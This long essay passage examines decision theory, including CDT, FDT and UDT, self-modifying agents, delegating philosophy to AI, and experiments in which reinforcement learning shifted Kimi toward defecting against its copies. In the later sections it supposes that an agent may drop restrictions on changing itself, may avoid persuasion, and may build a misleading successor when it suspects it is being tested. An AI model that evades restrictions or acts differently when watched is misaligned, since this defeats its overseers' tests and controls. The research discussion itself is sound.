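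Suppose a causal program gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. Omega scanned it at 6am, and it will face Newcomb's problem at 9am. Someone now gives it an essay defending FDT. The essay points out that functional agents usually find the million, but the program already believes that and still ranks a functional successor $1,000 below Son-of-CDT. The essay also argues that the program is wrong to hold the contents of the box fixed while it compares its options. If the program accepted this, it would expect a functional successor to do much better than Son-of-CDT instead of $1,000 worse.

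Whether a philosophical argument could change how an agent chooses depends on how the agent works. If its code contains a fixed routine that estimates causal effects and picks the option with the highest score, the agent could read every essay on decision theory, correctly predict which ones philosophers will find convincing, and go on choosing as before. An agent that acts on its beliefs about how it ought to choose could be persuaded, and it could also be unsure which theory is right.

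Uncertainty about which decision theory is right might be enough to make some agents converge. Suppose a program gives EDT probability c and CDT the rest, and weights each theory's valuation by these probabilities. In Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor, one-boxing is $979,000 better under EDT and $1,000 worse under CDT, so the program takes one box if c is above about 0.1%. Philosophers call a broader version of this argument the Evidentialist's Wager. In a large enough world, an altruist's choice is evidence about what very many similar agents do, so the stakes are much higher if EDT is right. But the Newcomb calculation assumes that a dollar counts equally under both theories, and it is unclear what would justify this. The program also needs a rule for weighing theories, and it can be uncertain about that rule too.

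The order of events also matters here. A causal agent that expects the essay to persuade it can weigh the consequences of reading it. By its present standard, being persuaded would cost it $1,000 for every early scan, so it has a reason to avoid reading the essay or to install a successor that no essay can persuade. An agent that suspected its standard might be wrong would have a reason to read it. Once Son-of-CDT is running, its policy already covers how to respond to arguments. Two identical programs could therefore end up permanently different because one thought about philosophy before rewriting itself and the other afterwards.

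Arguments don't clearly lead towards updatelessness either. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, later wrote that he was unsure whether it was "even on the right track", partly because he doubted whether people ought to pay in counterfactual mugging.

### Is a decision theory more like a value or a belief?

Yudkowsky has said that "there are multiple fixpoints in decision theory", because CDT develops into Son-of-CDT and not into FDT. He compared this to utility functions, where becoming more capable doesn't by itself give an AI system the goals people want it to have.

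A participant in an online discussion of this remark extended the comparison, suggesting that decision theory is probably more like values than like empirical beliefs. Intelligence helps people settle a disagreement about the distance to the Moon, because they can measure it, but people who want different things may go on wanting them however intelligent they become. The participant's evidence was that causal and evidential agents modify themselves into different kinds of agents.

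Another participant thought this extremely unlikely to be right, and suggested that greater intelligence reliably leads agents to cooperate with their copies. The first participant answered that causal agents' successors do cooperate with some copies, but still behave differently from evidential agents' successors. Someone else gave the example of twins too far away for any signal to reach. The critic granted this, but suggested that decision theories might converge within classes, as Bayesian priors do. Priors don't all converge, because an agent that assigns zero probability to something will never come to believe it. The critic guessed that all actual minds would belong to one class, but noted that nobody had studied this.

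A coin shows how priors converge. Suppose it lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Anna is 99% sure the rate is 60%, Bruno is 99% sure it is 40%, and Clara is certain it is 40%. They watch 120 tosses, 72 of them heads. Each head beyond the number of tails multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, so the 24 extra heads multiply them by about 17,000. Bruno is now 99.4% sure the rate is 60%, but Clara is still certain it is 40% and will remain so however many more tosses she sees.

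CDT and EDT have no equivalent of the coin. Evidence brings Anna and Bruno together because they had expected different things, whereas a causal and an evidential agent with the same information expect the same observations. Either agent changes itself because of a loss that it can already foresee.

The classes would also have to be very small, because even two causal programs can disagree permanently if they became able to rewrite themselves at different times. By contrast, Bayesians who differ only in when they began watching the coin don't disagree permanently if they can share what they saw.

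The comparison with values also has a weakness. An agent that wants only paperclips loses no paperclips by continuing to want them, whereas a causal agent expects to lose money by remaining causal. Reflection therefore eliminates many starting points, including unmodified CDT and EDT whenever their followers expect problems in which they would do better by changing. The remaining theories agree about a lot. For example, Son-of-CDT and Son-of-EDT both cooperate with copies made after they changed, and both refuse Evidential Blackmail. Where they still disagree, decision theories are more like values, because each agent counts the other's behaviour as a loss.

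The critic pointed out that values aren't simply given, either. A human or an AI system may represent only part of what it wants, and working out the rest takes reasoning that depends on its beliefs and decision theory. If agents converged on how to reason, some of their values might converge too. This is plausible for agents that haven't settled what they want, but less so for a program with an explicit utility function and a fixed way of evaluating acts.

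Even beliefs converge only under favourable conditions. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues) describes the standard result that people with different opinions who keep receiving the same evidence will almost surely become certain of the truth. This requires, among other things, that nobody start with extreme opinions like Clara's. The paper also examines ways the result fails, including an extreme case in which an agent's probabilities converge to certainty about something false. A similar problem affects Solomonoff prediction, an idealized method that considers every computable pattern and favours the simpler ones. Its different versions converge as data accumulate, but no computer can run them, and the approximations a computer could run do not always converge. Agents that would agree if they were ideal might therefore disagree in practice.

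### Can CDT be true if nobody should follow it?

Much of the disagreement about whether CDT is correct comes from two uses of the word "theory". It can mean a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for judging which choices are rational, or a decision procedure, which is whatever an agent runs in order to choose. Utilitarians have long relied on the same distinction. They can hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, and also that people should follow ordinary moral rules, because people who try to calculate the happiness each time tend to do harm.

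Ben Garfinkel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, applied this to decision theory in a 2019 debate with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. It took place in the comments on a question-and-answer thread opened by Shlegeris, *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. Garfinkel thought that philosophers usually mean a criterion when they talk about CDT, and that AI safety researchers usually mean a procedure. He compared two criteria:

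- Causal: an act is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value.
- Updateless: an act is rational only if the procedure that would produce the most expected value over the agent's lifetime would choose it.

Someone who accepts the causal criterion can consistently build an AI system that doesn't apply it. If the system will face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, building a one-boxer causes the best result and is therefore rational. The system's later choice to leave the $1,000 behind is irrational by the same criterion. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report on a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, treats it as a standard view in philosophy that being irrational is sometimes beneficial.

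Both criteria seem to recommend building one-boxers, so Garfinkel doubted that it mattered much in practice which one was true. The criteria do agree if the predictor will study the finished system. But if she has already made her prediction from the builder's earlier plans, someone applying the causal criterion would build a two-boxer. Garfinkel's wording of the updateless criterion doesn't settle this case, because it leaves open whether an earlier prediction counts as part of what a procedure "would produce". A causal and an evidential reasoner could both accept that wording and still build different systems. Later in the debate, Garfinkel became less sure how far the criteria would agree about how to design AI systems.

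Bensinger replied that defenders of FDT don't overlook the distinction, and that one of their main complaints about CDT is that it doesn't recommend its own use. In Bensinger's view, a causal agent that adds a helpful rule of thumb but keeps CDT as its standard for choosing rules will go on losing by that standard, so it has to give up CDT there too. It then adopts a less natural theory that treats copies differently depending on when they were made.

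Bensinger illustrates this with voters who do better if they all vote the same way. One of them became Son-of-CDT at age 20. She coordinates with the others based on similarities in their thinking that came from a summer they spent together after that birthday, but not on similarities that came from their shared childhood. Bensinger sees no principled reason for this difference.

Garfinkel thought such an agent would ignore non-causal correlations altogether, because changing only herself wouldn't cause anyone else to vote differently. The definition of Son-of-CDT partly supports this. If she and her friends merely read the same book that summer, her change at 20 had no effect on what they thought, so their resemblance gives her no reason to cooperate. If she talked them into her way of thinking, or they could observe how she would vote, her change did have effects, and she counts them. The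 rule is therefore simpler than Bensinger's description suggests, since only the effects of the change at 20 matter. But it still makes her treat equally reliable resemblances differently depending on their origin.

### Does recommending another theory count against CDT?

Philosophers call a criterion self-effacing if it recommends that people not try to follow it. Garfinkel accepted that the causal criterion is self-effacing and that this is some evidence against it, but pointed out that the updateless criterion has an awkward consequence too. It violates a principle he called "Don't Make Things Worse", under which it isn't rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse.

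The example is Bomb, which the philosopher William MacAskill used against FDT. An agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and left it empty otherwise. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see the bomb in Left and knows that taking Left means burning to death.

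Causal and evidential agents pay $100 to take Right. An agent that follows the policy with the highest prior expected value takes Left and dies, unless it counts death as worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. An agent with a policy of taking Left loses nothing unless the predictor errs, which happens once in 10²⁴ cases, while an agent with a policy of taking Right pays $100 almost every time. Replying to MacAskill, Demski explained that UDT judges policies by their expected utility "according to the prior", and said he had the same standard in mind for FDT. By that standard, the agent looking at the bomb is like a gambler who took excellent odds and lost. The agent might object that, unlike the gambler, it can still avoid the loss by paying $100.

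Bensinger also argued that following "Don't Make Things Worse" in every case makes things worse overall, and that a causal agent would rewrite itself to stop following it. The agent would then lack the feature that made CDT attractive, so Bensinger asked why it should not go all the way to UDT. By the causal agent's standard, the earlier steps gained money, but the remaining step loses $1,000 at every early scan and $50 million in Retro Blackmail. Having taken the profitable steps does not commit it to taking an unprofitable one. Bensinger's question is better addressed to a philosopher who is still deciding which standard to accept, and who may reasonably prefer the simpler theory.

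Self-effacement can't refute a theory by itself, because any theory recommends its own replacement if someone will pay enough for the switch. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that the correct theory of rationality may be self-effacing. Limiting the test to fair problems strengthens the case against CDT, but that case then relies on the judgment that a good theory ought to pass. Garfinkel gave more weight to "Don't Make Things Worse", while admitting to having little to support this beyond intuition, and Bensinger gave more weight to the losses. They didn't disagree about what any of the agents would do, and better reasoning about the cases wouldn't obviously have changed either one's mind.

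There may also be no correct criterion for agents to converge on, a possibility Garfinkel mentioned. In that case, an agent that reasoned perfectly about philosophy would discover this and still need some way to choose.

### Advice and design

One response is that the theories answer different questions. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* attributes the long stalemate between academic philosophers and their critics to this difference, and quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that much of the disagreement is about language and which questions are interesting. MacAskill similarly complained that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". On this view, CDT and EDT assess single acts and UDT assesses policies, so they don't conflict, just as judging a chess move doesn't conflict with judging a style of play.

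Demski rejected this reconciliation in 2026. He distinguishes a theory that gives advice from one that guides design. An adviser starts from what someone believes and wants at one moment and says which of the available options to take. A designer builds something, puts it into a situation and sees how it performs. Demski defines the objects they work with as follows:

- Decision point: (s, A), where s is the agent's beliefs and preferences and A is the set of available actions.
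- Decision procedure: a function d that assigns an action to every decision point.
- Decision problem: a function that takes a procedure d and returns an outcome and its utility.

A decision problem can apply d to several decision points, including ones that a predictor only imagines. The problem has no access to the code that computes d, so it meets one version of the fairness condition.

In a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, Omega puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if the agent would leave the small box even on seeing the large one empty. An adviser whose client sees an empty large box will recommend taking the $1,000 in the small one. A designer compares procedures. A procedure that would take the $1,000 finds the large box empty and earns $1,000, while one that would leave it finds the large box full. The adviser's recommendation is no use to the designer, because the better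 procedure never encounters an empty large box.

Demski uses the same idea to explain what seems wrong with the Smoking Lesion problem, where a hidden lesion makes smoking a sign of cancer but not a cause of it. CDT recommends smoking. But if everyone followed CDT, and knew it, they would all smoke whether or not they had the lesion, and smoking would no longer be a sign of cancer. A designer therefore can't put a CDT agent into the problem without giving it false beliefs about people like itself. Demski calls a problem calibrated if the beliefs it gives the agent match what happens when the agent's decision procedure runs. He thinks it is unfair to blame a procedure for choosing badly when the beliefs it was given are false.

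This argument looks like it could persuade a causal agent to become updateless, but that depends on how strict calibration should be. On the looser of Demski's two definitions, Omega is allowed to imagine an agent that wrongly believes the coin really landed heads. Counterfactual mugging then counts as calibrated, and UDT gives the best design for every calibrated problem. On the stricter definition, the imagined agent has to know that it might be imaginary. An ordinary updating agent may then pay without being updateless because, as Stastny discusses, it might be the simulation. Demski prefers the looser definition because it seems to cover more cases, but says he could come to think that both cover the same cases.

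A designer is also in an unusual position, because any design she tries out appears in every part of the problem at once, including in the agent the predictor imagines. A causal agent could agree that one-boxing designs win this comparison, since it would build one itself if all the predictions were still to come. But at 9am the scan is three hours old, so the agent is not in that position. It would have to be persuaded to choose as if it were, which is the original point of disagreement between CDT and UDT.

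Demski also argues for the updateless side without appealing to a designer. We can recognize agents in nature because their parts serve common purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and its heart pumps blood. Good advice for such an agent shouldn't set its parts against each other, as CDT does when the agent at 7am would pay to restrain the agent at 9am. But Demski leaves room for agents that update. An agent that cares only about the actual world learns something about what it cares about when it finds out how Omega's coin landed, so it may refuse to pay without any conflict of purpose. Two agents could both accept the principle and still behave differently because they care about different worlds.

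Philosophers defending different decision theories may have been answering different questions, but that doesn't settle which question an agent should ask in Newcomb's problem. The agent can judge two-boxing the best act and one-boxing the best policy, but it still has to take either one box or two.

### Leaving the question to an AI

The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was called until 2013, expected a self-improving AI to start with many flawed parts and replace them with better ones. The online discussion of values and beliefs began when someone asked why the AI's decision theory couldn't be one of those parts. An early system could notice that rivals might exploit it, study the problem as human researchers were doing, and fix it.

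Yudkowsky explained in 2012 why he distrusted plans of this kind. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, not because they are well-specified questions that need more computing power than a human has. Anyone who knew the procedure could probably find the answer with fairly little computation. He asked readers to imagine someone announcing a program that needed a thousand processor-years to solve the problem of free will. The argument is strongest against a program whose designers must specify the method in advance, and weaker against a system that learns from people how to reason, since people make some progress in philosophy without being able to write down how they do it.

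Any decision theory that people come up with may have flaws, perhaps in how it handles bargaining or how quickly it leads an agent to make commitments. Dai therefore argued in 2019 that it could be dangerous to put a superhuman amount of computation into anything except philosophy, at least until philosophical reasoning supported doing something else. Ideally, an early AI would work out decision theory by reasoning well about it, rather than by using its current theory to calculate what it would gain from a change.

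Dai worries that an AI might do the philosophy badly, less by settling on CDT or Son-of-CDT than by making some subtler mistake, such as weakening its bargaining position by simulating another agent for too long. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, asks whether AI systems' philosophical competence will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. There is reason to fear that it will, because a computer can check a proof or run a program, but no comparable test shows whether an argument about Newcomb's problem is sound.

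Christiano was less worried. Scott Garrabrant had complained that "Son of X" is an opaque description, because one has to work out what agent X would turn into before predicting what the result would do. Christiano asked why this should matter to someone deciding whether to build X. He argued that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. He also thought other problems were more urgent, such as getting AI systems to learn what people want from limited feedback, and that a better understanding of systems built for limited tasks might make questions about decision theory obsolete.

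Christiano is right that X adds no new source of error by replacing itself if it reasons well and has the standard we want. But people can have good grounds for trusting X in one kind of decision and not in another. If X is a causal program, it might manage a power grid for years without meeting a problem on which CDT and EDT disagree. That record would justify trusting it with the grid, but would be little evidence of how it would handle a rewrite that permanently settles its response to every early prediction.

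In 2018, Yudkowsky recommended restricting the program. He thought a causal agent might be safe enough for a limited task if it considered only things near it in space, time and probability, and could not freely modify itself. He thought its builders should still understand the more advanced theories to know which restrictions it needs. He compared this to choosing a method for sorting a list. He would trust a programmer who understood the harder method and chose the easier one because it was simpler to debug, but not one who chose it because it was the best they could understand.

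An AI system that is good at everything that can be tested may still not be safe to trust with this question. In an invented dialogue, two copies of such a system discuss whether to cooperate with superintelligences in other universes. One estimates a probability of 0.213 that a certain kind of distant mind decides as it does. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind this number, and the first replies that they worked well in the past. But those past successes were accurate forecasts and good results nearby. Using them to justify a judgment about other universes takes a further principle, which no such record can test. The copies then plan to idealize their developers' recorded opinions, but find that they don't know what "idealize" means.

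Some people think that philosophy may have no correct method, only habits that humans picked up from their circumstances. DiGiovanni suggests that this possibility gives people more reason to work on philosophy before delegating it to AI systems, even though it might seem to make the choice of a system's method unimportant. If there is a right answer, a sufficiently capable system might find it from many starting points. Without one, the system's conclusions will depend on the attitudes it starts with, and people who care about the outcome will want to choose those attitudes themselves.

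An agent could also try to make its policy open to persuasion. Open-minded updatelessness lets an agent revise its prior when it discovers new possibilities. A broader version would let it revise its plans in whatever way a maximally wise version of itself would endorse. The agent must then define "maximally wise", and it may do so badly. Suppose it commits to doing what it would have wanted at the start if it had had its present hypotheses and rules for setting priors. If it later stops thinking that good reasoning requires priors, the commitment will still refer to them, and the agent will be locked into a view it no longer holds.

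The participant who compared decision theories to values proposed a more cautious approach, in which designers might make AI systems "decision-theoretically corrigible". Such systems would try not to act on decision theories that humans might reject on reflection, and would help humans work out which ones they accept. The participant had no opinion on whether this approach is more promising for decision theories than for values.

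Better reasoning would help most when waiting does little harm. A system that hasn't yet rewritten itself could leave its decision theory alone while people think. But a causal agent expects each day of delay to put more predictions beyond its influence, so it has a reason to drop the restriction on changing its decision theory, unless that restriction is part of the standard by which it judges such changes. Some problems also have no neutral option. In Retro Blackmail, accepting the patch makes sense only if the prediction varies with the choice, and declining it makes sense only if the prediction is fixed. If the system asks its human overseers instead, the researcher making the prediction has to anticipate their answer, and the overseers must choose between the same two assumptions.

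## What do today's language models show?

Unlike the agents described so far, language models are not given an explicit standard for ranking possible successors. Developers adjust a model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output is close to what they want, and its behaviour in Newcomb-like problems is mostly a by-product. It is therefore unclear what X in S(X, t, B) would be for a language model.

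### How training shapes a model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a typical training sequence. Anthropic first trained the models on internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models, then trained them further to act as an assistant with the values described in a document called Claude's constitution. This later stage usually includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the weights change to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

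A language model doesn't choose how training changes it. Reinforcement learning can turn a model that cooperates with its copies into one that defects, even if the original model would have considered the change a loss. A self-modifying agent that reasoned correctly, however, would never replace itself with a successor it considered worse.

Some people expect self-modification to matter later. In one online discussion, a participant suggested that a haphazardly trained system would work out a decision theory only once it was capable enough to make itself coherent, and would probably choose one from the functional decision theory (FDT) family. Another participant expected AI systems to pick up pieces of FDT from human habits such as voting, and to keep them because they remain useful on reflection. Both expectations depend on the dispositions the system has when it starts to reflect, which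 training determines.

Models already do some of the work of building other models. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) reports results on PostTrainBench, which measures how much an AI system can improve an open-weight model. Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% by itself and 44.7% as part of Locus, a research system from the company Intology. But the benchmark sets the goal in advance, so Locus has little opportunity to apply its own decision theory. A model comes closer to choosing its successor when it also decides which situations to train for and which answers to reward.

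### What models say about decision theory

Most leading models answer that they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (jacktlab, 2025) found this answer in every major model tested. None of the models cited FDT, though some gave FDT-like reasoning and others explicitly preferred EDT.

In an informal survey in early 2026, seven language models were asked for their "personal" answers to Newcomb's problem and to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about how confident to be that a coin landed heads after waking with no memory of any earlier awakening. Three of the models were Chinese (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) and four were American (Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5). All seven took one box and gave one third as the probability of heads.

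The surveyor then reduced the million dollars to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, and Gemini became much less confident. The surveyor thought the models that didn't switch were acting more on principle, but neither EDT nor FDT always recommends one box here. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010. Taking one box is worth more only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok calculated roughly these values and still took one box, so it may have been repeating the usual answer to a famous puzzle.

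The surveyor also asked about the Smoking Lesion. Qwen declined to give a personal answer, and the other six models chose to smoke, as CDT and FDT recommend. The surveyor concluded that the models were closest to FDT, whose standard answers are to take one box and to smoke. However, many defenders of EDT think their theory also recommends smoking once the agent takes its own desires into account. The survey also used only a few conversations per model, and the models' stated confidence changed between conversations.

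A larger test began with a 2024 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, which found that models that did better on questions about decision theory, and on general tests, were more likely to one-box. The current benchmark, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, 407 have objectively correct answers and 130 ask about a model's own attitudes. Guessing would get 40% of the first group right, while Fable 5 got 98%, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues. Fable 5 can therefore nearly always work out what the theories imply.

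The attitude questions mainly separate CDT from EDT, and FDT usually gives the same answer as EDT. Emery Cooper, who checked the questions, looked at those on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Excluding some that measure attitudes poorly, Cooper counted 17, and ordinary EDT differed from both FDT and an updateless form of EDT on only two of them. A high EDT score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would pay in counterfactual mugging.

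When models can name any theory, they often choose FDT. In a comparison from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to name the correct decision theory 100 times. Both answered FDT every time, though Fable often added that it liked the whole family of similar theories.

### Convergence or shared text?

More capable models tend to reject CDT more often, which supports the view that better reasoners reject it. Across all the models tested on DTBench, the correlation between answering the capability questions correctly and rejecting CDT on the attitude questions was about 0.8. It was 0.97 among Anthropic's models and about 0.55 among OpenAI's. Stronger models' better understanding of each scenario doesn't fully explain the trend, because a model's overall ability still helped to predict its attitude after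 controlling for how well it understood the scenario.

But the models were also trained on many of the same arguments. Most were probably trained on LessWrong, where much of the work on UDT and FDT appeared, and companies may train their models on the output of rivals' models. jacktlab suggests that when laboratories copy one another's successes, a slight bias in one model could spread to the rest. Newer models may also have learned more about which views their developers or users hold. A commenter on the Kimi experiment points out that people who bring up FDT usually like it, so a model may be giving them the answer they expect.

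The wording of the question also affects the answer. Another tester found that Fable took both boxes by default, but only one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. This change is hard to reconcile with a settled commitment to FDT, despite the 100 identical answers.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing discussions of decision theory from a model's training data and seeing whether it still came to reject CDT as it became more capable. They could also give one model more time to reason. DTBench compared effort settings, but the results were too noisy to show much.

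The agreement wouldn't show that self-modifying agents converge, even if better reasoning explains it. Models trained on similar text have similar starting points, so they could all reach the same endpoint even if that endpoint depends heavily on where they start. To test for path dependence, researchers need models that start with different decision theories, and reinforcement learning is one way to produce them.

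### What reinforcement learning rewards

Training also has fixed points. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied programs that estimate how much each action is worth and increasingly take the one they rate highest. They proved that if such a program keeps trying every action, and if its estimates become accurate and its policy settles down, then that policy is ratifiable: every action the program takes is among the best available, given that it follows that policy.

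In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with the same probability that the program takes only that box, and the other box always holds 5. A program that always takes only the opaque box gets 10, and one that always takes both gets 5. But whatever the program's probability of one-boxing, taking both boxes pays 5 more on any given try, so taking both is the only ratifiable policy.

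Other problems have several ratifiable policies. Suppose the program has to match a partner that follows the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A a third of the time are all ratifiable. A program that starts by choosing A less than a third of the time gets more from B, so it tends to end up always choosing B, even though always choosing A would give it twice as much. The endpoint of training can therefore depend on the starting point even when the program doesn't reflect.

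Developers usually train language models with different algorithms, but these can create the same pressure. The Kimi experiment used a prisoner's dilemma between copies. Each copy got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The model made 16 attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt's score was its average payoff against the other 15. Training then changed the weights according to how far each score was above or below the group's average.

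| Cooperators among the 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With 12 cooperators, for example, each cooperator meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, and scores (11 − 4) / 15 = 0.47. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and scores 24 / 15 = 1.60. Defecting beats cooperating by about 1.13 in every mixed group, so training makes defection more likely, although the group's average score falls as defection spreads.

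A commenter on the experiment took the falling average as proof that the algorithm was badly wrong. Others replied that standard reinforcement learning works this way, because it compares attempts while holding the behaviour of the other copies fixed. The trained model would outscore the original against any given opponent. CDT also holds the copy's choice fixed, which is why researchers suspected that such training might lead models towards CDT.

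This pressure depends on how developers assign the scores. If they rewarded each attempt for the pair's total instead, a pair of cooperators would earn 2, a mixed pair 1 and a pair of defectors 0, so training would favour cooperation. The starting point also matters. If all 16 attempts cooperate, they score the same and the weights don't change, so a model that never defected would keep cooperating.

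The experimenters discuss using this as a defence, by teaching a model to follow whatever policy it would want all its instances to follow. The defence would fail if the reward for defecting against a cooperator rose from 2 to 4, because instances that all cooperate with probability p would then earn 3p − 2p² on average, which is highest at p = 0.75. The model would defect a quarter of the time, and training would reinforce those defections. Giving the model an outside source of randomness might help, because training could then reward it for following the random draw correctly instead of for defecting more often.

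### Training Kimi to defect

The experiment tested whether training a model to defect would also change its opinions about decision theory. It used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and 32 prompts on which the model had cooperated at different rates before training. Each of the 70 training steps used 16 attempts at every prompt, for a total of 35,840 attempts.

In one prompt, two copies of the model run market stalls, and each chooses whether to hold its price or slash it. Others offer a choice between two symbols, or score a haiku by whether it mentions a river. None of the prompts contains words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognized the problem. In a sample from the first step, it reasoned that a copy reading the same sheet would make the same choice, and held its price. At step 70, it noted that a copy ran the other stall, but argued that slashing was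 better whatever the copy did, and slashed its price.

Kimi's stated opinions changed too. In 1,000 samples of a question about which decision theory is correct, it became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The net change was about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Only 3 of those 24 answers were to questions about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. The other questions were abstract or involved predictors, several parties, or games in which everyone does best by cooperating. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the change.

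The prompts may have helped the effect spread. Several include a statement that the model's choice has no causal effect on the copy's, which could have encouraged causal reasoning in general. Repeating the experiment without that statement would help test this.

The experimenters claim only that this kind of training can have this effect. They kept their tasks simple to make the effect easy to find, and they think it very unlikely that companies will train released models on tasks so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Companies may do much more multi-agent training, but more varied tasks could push models towards CDT much less, and later training might easily reverse the effect. The experimenters have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

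The defections in the experiment may also not all come from CDT. Two samples from the same model can differ, so cooperating is only partial evidence that the copy cooperates. With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating only if doing so raises the probability that the copy cooperates by more than 0.5. An evidential reasoner that initially considered every cooperation rate equally likely would defect, because that probability would be two thirds after cooperating and one third after defecting, a difference of only one third. One commenter who generally prefers FDT thought FDT should probably recommend defecting here too. Kimi may have moved towards CDT because people often use CDT to justify defection, even though other theories can also recommend it.

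Whether Kimi expressed its new opinion also depended on which question it was asked. Before training, it agreed in none of 20 tries that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and after training it agreed in 18 of 20. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour there, it said no all 20 times both before and after training. Its written reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong led it back to the arguments for cooperating.

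### From opinions to successors

A model may favor one decision theory in conversation, follow another when something is at stake, and build a successor that follows a third. Kimi's opinions and choices moved in the same direction, which is some evidence that the two are connected. But no version of Kimi had to design a successor, and a model that recommends FDT in conversation might build whatever scores highest on its developers' test.

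Commercial pressure may not settle which theory a model would pass on. In the discussion of the Kimi experiment, one commenter argued that companies will want their models to cooperate with one another. Another replied that Son-of-CDT would satisfy the companies, since it cooperates in the cases that make them money. The first commenter answered that training models to cooperate with copies would more likely strengthen FDT or EDT, because these are the main theories supporting cooperation that models have already learned. Models might instead learn to act as their developers would want. Their behaviour would then depend on the developers' decision theory, and a developer who follows CDT would want the model to treat predictions made before its training as settled.

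One inexpensive experiment would be to tell the trained Kimi that training had changed its view. A commenter wondered whether it would then regard the training as an illegitimate influence and return to its earlier view. If it did, an imposed change of theory might not survive reflection. If it defended CDT instead, that would be some evidence of path dependence, though only in its opinions.

A direct test would have models build successors. Researchers could start with copies of one model, train some to follow CDT and others to follow FDT, and check that they remained equally capable. Each would then design the training for a smaller model that will face Newcomb's problem, with the winnings going to the same charity in every case. In one version, the predictor studies the finished successor. In the other, she has already filled the boxes after studying only the builder. If the builders apply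 their theories consistently, the successors should act as follows:

| Builder | Predictor studies the successor | Predictor has already studied the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT | One box | Both boxes |
| Follows FDT | One box | One box |

If the CDT builders produced one-boxers in both versions, and more capable builders did so more often, that would support convergence. If they produced two-boxers only in the second version, and those successors built two-boxers in turn, that would support path dependence. Two-boxers in both versions would suggest that the builders had passed on their own habits without considering what would earn the most. Researchers could also vary when the builders read arguments for FDT, or how many early predictions the builders expect their successors to face.

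The second version needs an accurate early prediction. The predictor couldn't just run the builder in advance to see what it makes, because a CDT builder might suspect that it is in the trial run and build a one-boxer to get the million put in the box. The predictor would have to use other evidence, such as the builder's answers to other questions or measurements of its internal activity.
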